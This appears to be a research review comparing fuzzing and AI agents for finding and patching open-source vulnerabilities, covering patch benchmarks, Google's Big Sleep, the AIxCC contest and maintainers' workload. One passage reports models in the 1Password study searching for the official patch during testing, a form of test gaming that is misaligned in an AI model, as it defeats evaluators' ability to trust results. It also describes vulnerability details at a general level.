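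A task counted as solved only if the patch stopped both the original crash and the related crashes that the researchers had found by fuzzing. The patched program also had to pass the project's unit tests and produce the same output on harmless inputs as the correctly patched version. On average, the 11 agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of tasks but met all the conditions in 45.3%. For the best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 97.2% and 59.2%.

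Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any agent. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task lifted the best agent's score to only 61.5%. Among its failed patches that stopped the original crash, about half added a check close to the crash, as in the mruby example, and missed other routes to the same bug. The three leading AIxCC systems solved between 29.6% and 48.4% of the tasks, fewer than the general-purpose agents did with the same models. Shen and colleagues attribute part of this gap to fixed procedures that made up for the weaknesses of earlier models but now limit newer ones.

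The lowest rates come from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). The company sells security software and launched its research unit with this study, so it had a commercial interest in a striking result, but it has released the patches and test software for others to check. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet say in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that they chose six serious vulnerabilities whose official fixes changed several files, functions or code paths. All six became public between March and May 2026, too late for the models to have learned the fixes.

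Two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made 6,480 attempts at a patch with varying instructions, some of which were deliberately wrong about the cause or the kind of fix. 1Password excluded 400 attempts in which a model had looked for the official patch. 26.0% of patches succeeded, meaning they closed every known way to exploit the bug without wrongly changing the program's behavior. Another 20.1% fixed the bug but wrongly changed the program's behavior, and 53.9% left the bug in place, added a new one or both. The success rate was 31% when the instructions were correct and 15% when they were wrong.

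The grading is the weak point. The two models graded their own and each other's patches, and people reviewed the cases where they disagreed. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post about the original August paper, notes that the automated grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. But its main example suggests that the graders were too lenient. The Linux maintainers' first fix for one of the bugs contained a new error, and 248 AI patches contained the same error. The graders, which had that first fix as their answer key, caught the error in 24 of those patches. The post also quotes a success rate of 65.0% with correct guidance, but 1Password's page, which it updated in October, gives 31%, so that figure is best treated as unsettled.

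| Test | Vulnerabilities | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 63 planted bugs in C and Java | Passed automated checks and human review | About 57–71% |
| Shen and colleagues | 213 C and C++ bugs with the fix outside the crash report | Stopped related crashes, kept the same output and passed unit tests | 29.6–59.2% |
| 1Password | Six recent bugs with complex fixes | Closed all known exploits without wrong changes, as graded by models | 26.0% |

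PatchBench's best agents scored lower than Team Atlanta's despite using newer models, so the gap must come from PatchBench's harder bugs and stricter checks. 1Password chose even more complex bugs and often supplied misleading information, which OSS-Fuzz has no reason to do. Three of 1Password's six targets aren't written in C or C++.

OSS-Fuzz always has a crashing input to work from, as in the first two tests. Its typical bug is probably easier than those in PatchBench, since only 92 of SEC-bench's 300 bugs needed a fix outside the crash report. Newer models may also beat all of these results. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*, reports that a Google model initially available only to vetted defenders scored 88.2% on a related benchmark, SEC-bench Pro.

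### Checking patches without a reviewer

Google's plan to stop having its engineers review patches depends on automated checks that can catch wrong ones. For OSS-Fuzz, Kilian and Ingram list checks that the patch compiles, stops the crash and passes existing tests. In Team Atlanta's test, 20–40% of the patches that passed these same checks were wrong. CodeMender's checks go further and may well catch many such patches, but Google has given no error rate for CodeMender's checks.

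Comparing the program's output on harmless inputs would help catch wrong patches. When Shen and colleagues left out this check, the agents' average score rose by 8.1 percentage points. They read all 18 Codex patches that had failed only this check, and every one was wrong. But the check needs a correct patch for comparison, and a new bug doesn't have one yet. OSS-Fuzz could instead compare the patched program with the unpatched one, though this would also flag changes that a correct fix makes on purpose.

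Another option is to have a model judge the patches. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the 33 plausible patches for unfixed bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted all 12 correct patches but also nine of the 21 incorrect ones, and GPT-5 did worse overall. Models seem to be better at choosing between patches. Team Atlanta collected patches from several agents for the same bug and asked GPT-5.3 Codex to pick the best. Its choices almost always beat the best single agent on bugs where at least one patch was wrong, and three candidates were usually enough. Choosing can't help when every candidate is wrong, which PatchBench's 67 unsolved tasks suggest would happen fairly often with the harder bugs.

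## How Big Sleep and the AIxCC systems compare with the fuzzing route

Chang's plan keeps the fuzzer and uses a language model for the work around it. Google has also developed Big Sleep, an agent in which the model itself looks for bugs. The AIxCC contest tested systems that combined both methods.

### From Naptime to Big Sleep

Glazunov and Brand (2024), who work at Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, introduced Big Sleep's forerunner in *Project Naptime*. They wanted a model to work the way a human researcher does. The model reads code, forms a hypothesis about a mistake, writes an input to test the hypothesis and runs the program in a debugger. If nothing happens, it revises the input or the hypothesis. Naptime became Big Sleep later in 2024, when Project Zero teamed up with Google DeepMind.

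Google Project Zero (2024) gave the agent its first large test on SQLite. The team showed it recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for remaining related problems. Attackers often exploit bugs similar to ones that developers have already patched, and the team thought this narrower task suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search.

The agent found a bug in how SQLite handles column numbers. SQLite counts a table's columns from 0 and uses −1 for the ROWID, a number that identifies each row. The function seriesBestIndex subtracts 1 from the column number to get a position in an array. For the ROWID the result is −2, so the function writes to memory before the array. In the team's tests of an ordinary build, this corrupted a pointer that the function was about to use, and an attacker could probably exploit that.

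The agent, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, started from a change to the way SQLite processes search conditions and vaguely suspected that another function handled them wrongly. It adapted a test that came with the change, but the test needed an extension that this copy of SQLite lacked. The agent then searched the code for a feature it could use instead, chose generate_series, and wrote queries for it until SQLite crashed. It explained the cause precisely only after the crash. A one-line query that searched generate_series for ROWID 1 was enough to trigger the bug. SQLite's developers fixed it in October 2024, on the day they received the report and before the faulty code appeared in an official release.

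Fuzzing had missed the bug mainly because of how people had set it up. OSS-Fuzz's target for SQLite did not include generate_series, and another available target contained an older version of the function without the bug. Chang's plan was meant to close this kind of gap, but a better target might not have been enough. The Big Sleep team ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on the right program for 150 CPU-hours, with sample inputs that contained both necessary keywords, and AFL didn't find the bug. The run was equivalent to about six days on one processor core, far less than OSS-Fuzz spends on a project, and the team acknowledged that AFL is poorly suited to text formats such as SQL. The team thought a fuzzer built for the specific program would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

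In July 2025, Google Cloud announced that Big Sleep had used threat intelligence to find an SQLite vulnerability that attackers were about to exploit. In August, Google listed 20 vulnerabilities in open-source projects. *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that Big Sleep found and reproduced them by itself, and that a person checked the reports before they went out.

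The latest figures, for Chrome, come from a 2026 Google statement quoted in Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*. Google said that Big Sleep and CodeMender check all changes to Chrome's code every 24 hours, and that this stopped over 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users in May. The statement doesn't separate the two agents' contributions or attribute all 1,072 fixes in the headline to them.

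### How the two routes differ

| | Fuzzing with OSS-Fuzz-Gen | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A function that existing fuzz targets barely reach | In the SQLite test, a recent code change |
| Kinds of bug | Errors that a sanitizer detects, often out-of-bounds reads | Memory errors in both SQLite cases |
| Proof | An input that crashes the function under test | In the SQLite test, a query that crashes the whole program |
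| Cost | About $0.94 per target in model fees, plus computing | No figure given for the SQLite test |
| Who writes the fix | Maintainers, and CodeMender for eligible bugs since July 2026 | SQLite's developers in 2024 |

The difference in proof matters most for triage. Anyone who can send SQLite a query can send the one Big Sleep wrote, so nobody has to work out whether real input could reach the bug. When the proof is a crash in an inner function, someone still has to work that out.

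Fuzzing is cheaper to run than Big Sleep. Once a model has written a fuzz target, OSS-Fuzz can run it on every new version of the project without the model, while Big Sleep needs a model for every search. A fuzzer can also find a bug that nobody suspected, although the SQLite test showed that it may need a starting input very close to one that triggers the bug.

### AIxCC as a test of the whole chain

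Outside researchers have mostly tested the steps of Chang's plan separately. AIxCC came closest to testing the whole plan. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it with the health research agency ARPA-H. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analyzed the final using the competitors' code and the organizers' records. Many of these researchers, including members of the winning Team Atlanta, had competed in the final or helped organize it.

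Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final in 2025. Their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, and each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for model fees. The scored part consisted of 48 tasks from 24 open-source projects set up for OSS-Fuzz. The tasks contained 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C code and 23 in Java, and most were planted. Sixteen tasks required searching a whole project, and the other 32 required examining a code change.

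A correct patch earned up to six points, and an input that proved a bug existed earned up to two. Systems could gain another seven points by correctly linking the findings about one bug, or lose seven by linking them wrongly. Late answers earned less, and a high share of wrong answers reduced the total for the task. The organizers based the points on how much developer time each answer would save or waste.

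The AIxCC final left out the first three steps of Chang's plan. The organizers supplied the fuzz targets and did not score five projects that lacked them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future contest require systems to write their own targets.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. They also found 18 real bugs. Zhang and colleagues later put that count at 25, with patches for 12.

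DARPA gave the average cost as $152 per task, which is hard to reconcile with the spending that Zhang and colleagues list. Their figures total about $355,500 for the seven teams, or roughly $960 per team for each of the 53 projects. DARPA may have counted tasks differently. Team Atlanta spent $103,300 and submitted 31 correct patches, or about $3,300 per patch, including the cost of finding the bugs.

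### What decided the final

Reliability explained most of the differences in score. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. The systems in second and third place stopped making progress partway through, probably because building Wireshark, a network analysis program, filled about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system with ordinary fuzzing and a basic patching agent could have finished in the top three if it had run without failures. This favors Chang's route in one respect, since OSS-Fuzz already builds and runs projects on a large scale.

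Ordinary fuzzing also found more than half of the contest's vulnerabilities. When Zhang and colleagues later ran standard fuzzers on all 63, they found 34. These included 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter formats. The organizers had made many of the C bugs easy to find so that they would test patching rather than discovery.

One finalist, 42-b3yond-6ug, relied on traditional fuzzing and program analysis and used LLMs for supporting tasks such as writing starting inputs. It earned the second-highest score for finding bugs, 70.1 points against Team Atlanta's 79.6, but lost most of its patching points because of a fault in how it submitted patches.

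LLMs clearly helped with the harder bugs. The finalists found 22 vulnerabilities that the standard fuzzers had missed, 15 of them in tasks where the system was given a code change, similar to Big Sleep's test on SQLite. Models could also build a valid PDF or compressed input that would reach the faulty code, whereas random changes usually break the file. They failed when an input required several steps of encryption and encoding, because their errors built up across the steps.

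Patching remained less reliable than finding. About 84% of Team Atlanta's patches and 79% of Trail of Bits' were correct. The third- and fourth-place teams got 32% and 23% right, mainly because they submitted many bad patches on one or two tasks.

### Google's advice and the systems' later use

Google's OSS-Fuzz and Security Engineering teams helped design AIxCC. In June 2024, Google published the teams' attempt at an example challenge, which used mostly conventional tools, along with advice for competitors. Their fuzzer struggled to find a bug in the Linux kernel even after hours, unless they gave it inputs close to the answer. They suggested that an LLM could read the fuzz target and write such inputs, or a script to generate them. Six of the seven finalists used LLMs this way.

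The teams patched each bug by identifying the change that had introduced it and undoing parts of that change until the crash stopped and the tests still passed. They called this brute force and expected it to fail on subtle bugs, so they recommended trying LLMs or agents. They also suggested using LLMs to reduce false alarms from static analysis, which looks for errors in code without running it.

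Google promised to bring advances from the contest into OSS-Fuzz, but the most direct link so far comes from outside Google. All seven finalists released their code, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were largely unusable by anyone else, because the teams had built them for a cloud setup that closed after the final. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines.

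OSS-CRS lets people run such systems on their own computers, combine several and limit what each spends on models. It accepts projects in OSS-Fuzz's format, so it can work on more than 1,000 projects without separate preparation. Chin and colleagues moved Team Atlanta's system to OSS-CRS and found ten new bugs, three of them severe, in eight OSS-Fuzz projects.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, adopted OSS-CRS in April 2026. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that Team Atlanta had by then used it to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects. The foundation still plans to have people check reports and patches before maintainers receive them.

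### The case for keeping fuzzing

When OSS-Fuzz began sending automated patches in July 2026, Kilian and Ingram argued that fuzzing was still necessary. They wrote that agents that only scan code often raise false alarms, which developers then have to investigate. Even without the false alarms, most projects could not afford to run the best models continuously over a large codebase. OSS-Fuzz is free for maintainers and, they wrote, has a "near-zero false positive rate".

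The best counterargument is that agents have found vulnerabilities in heavily tested software. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes the security company AISLE, whose AI system discovered all twelve vulnerabilities that OpenSSL announced on 27 January 2026. AISLE says it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE numbers. OSS-Fuzz-Gen's best-known find was a low-severity bug in OpenSSL.

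Microsoft has had similar success with a scanner called MDASH. Former members of Team Atlanta helped to build it, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026), by the first author of the AIxCC study, describes MDASH's use on the Linux kernel. The 59 reports led to 33 CVE numbers and 38 fixes that the kernel's developers accepted. For eight of the bugs, the researchers built working attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

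These results show that agents find serious bugs that years of fuzzing missed. They don't address the complaint about false alarms, because they exclude the findings that people discarded instead of reporting.

The argument about cost is getting weaker, partly because of Google's own work. ThaiCERT's *Google launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (2026) describes a smaller, cheaper model intended for frequent scanning. CodeMender can call it several times and combine the results into one report. In a test on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, the model produced 55 confirmed findings. Google can evidently afford to scan Chrome every day, but a volunteer project might still struggle to pay for even a cheap model, while OSS-Fuzz is free.

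Kilian and Ingram gave no figures for their "near-zero" claim. It is plausible for the established service, which mostly runs targets written by people, although Sheng and colleagues found that a few of those targets also cause false crashes. It does not hold for the generated targets in Chang's plan, since OSS-Fuzz-Gen's own agents labeled about 70% of crashes false in the 2025 test. If OSS-Fuzz generated targets continuously, it would have to solve much the same problem that Kilian and Ingram see in agents.

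Some agents also test the bugs they find rather than relying only on reading the code. Big Sleep produced a query that crashed SQLite, and all 43 of Team Atlanta's distinct proofs in the AIxCC final were valid. A tool's false-alarm rate therefore seems to depend less on whether it uses a fuzzer or an agent than on whether it has to show that a realistic input triggers the bug.

### The maintainers' objection

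Even a report of a real bug gives a maintainer work to do. Chin and colleagues recount that in 2025 maintainers of FFmpeg, a widely used set of video tools, criticized Google for reporting valid bugs without supplying patches and called the reports "CVE slop". A better-known complaint, from the developers of curl, a tool for transferring data, was about AI-written reports of unconfirmed bugs. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) says curl stopped paying for bug reports to remove the incentive to submit them. Better triage would help curl, but FFmpeg's maintainers would still have to fix valid bugs reported without patches.

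Reporting a bug without a patch can be reasonable, because attackers may already know about the bug, as they did with the SQLite vulnerability of July 2025. But a report protects users only once someone has written and released a fix.

The number of reports makes this harder. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, while some now get hundreds at once. A maintainer of the image software ImageMagick says reading and understanding one report takes 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, 200 reports would take 100 to 200 hours before anyone began a repair.

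ImageMagick was one of six projects in a pilot that GitHub and its parent company Microsoft described in November 2026. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) report that the pilot reduced MDASH's thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports. According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, GitHub's security staff removed duplicates, and then seven Microsoft researchers confirmed the remaining bugs by hand and worked out how to fix them. The manual checks took about two days per project.

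By 15 November maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 bugs, and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release. A maintainer of Netty, a Java networking library in the pilot, said that fixing vulnerabilities had replaced finding them as the bottleneck, because fixes depended on the maintainers' limited time.

In Google's July 2026 announcement, Kilian and Ingram responded to this objection without mentioning FFmpeg. They accepted that finding more vulnerabilities adds to maintainers' work, and pointed to the tested patches that OSS-Fuzz now attaches to its reports. The announcement does not offer such patches for bugs that Big Sleep reports.
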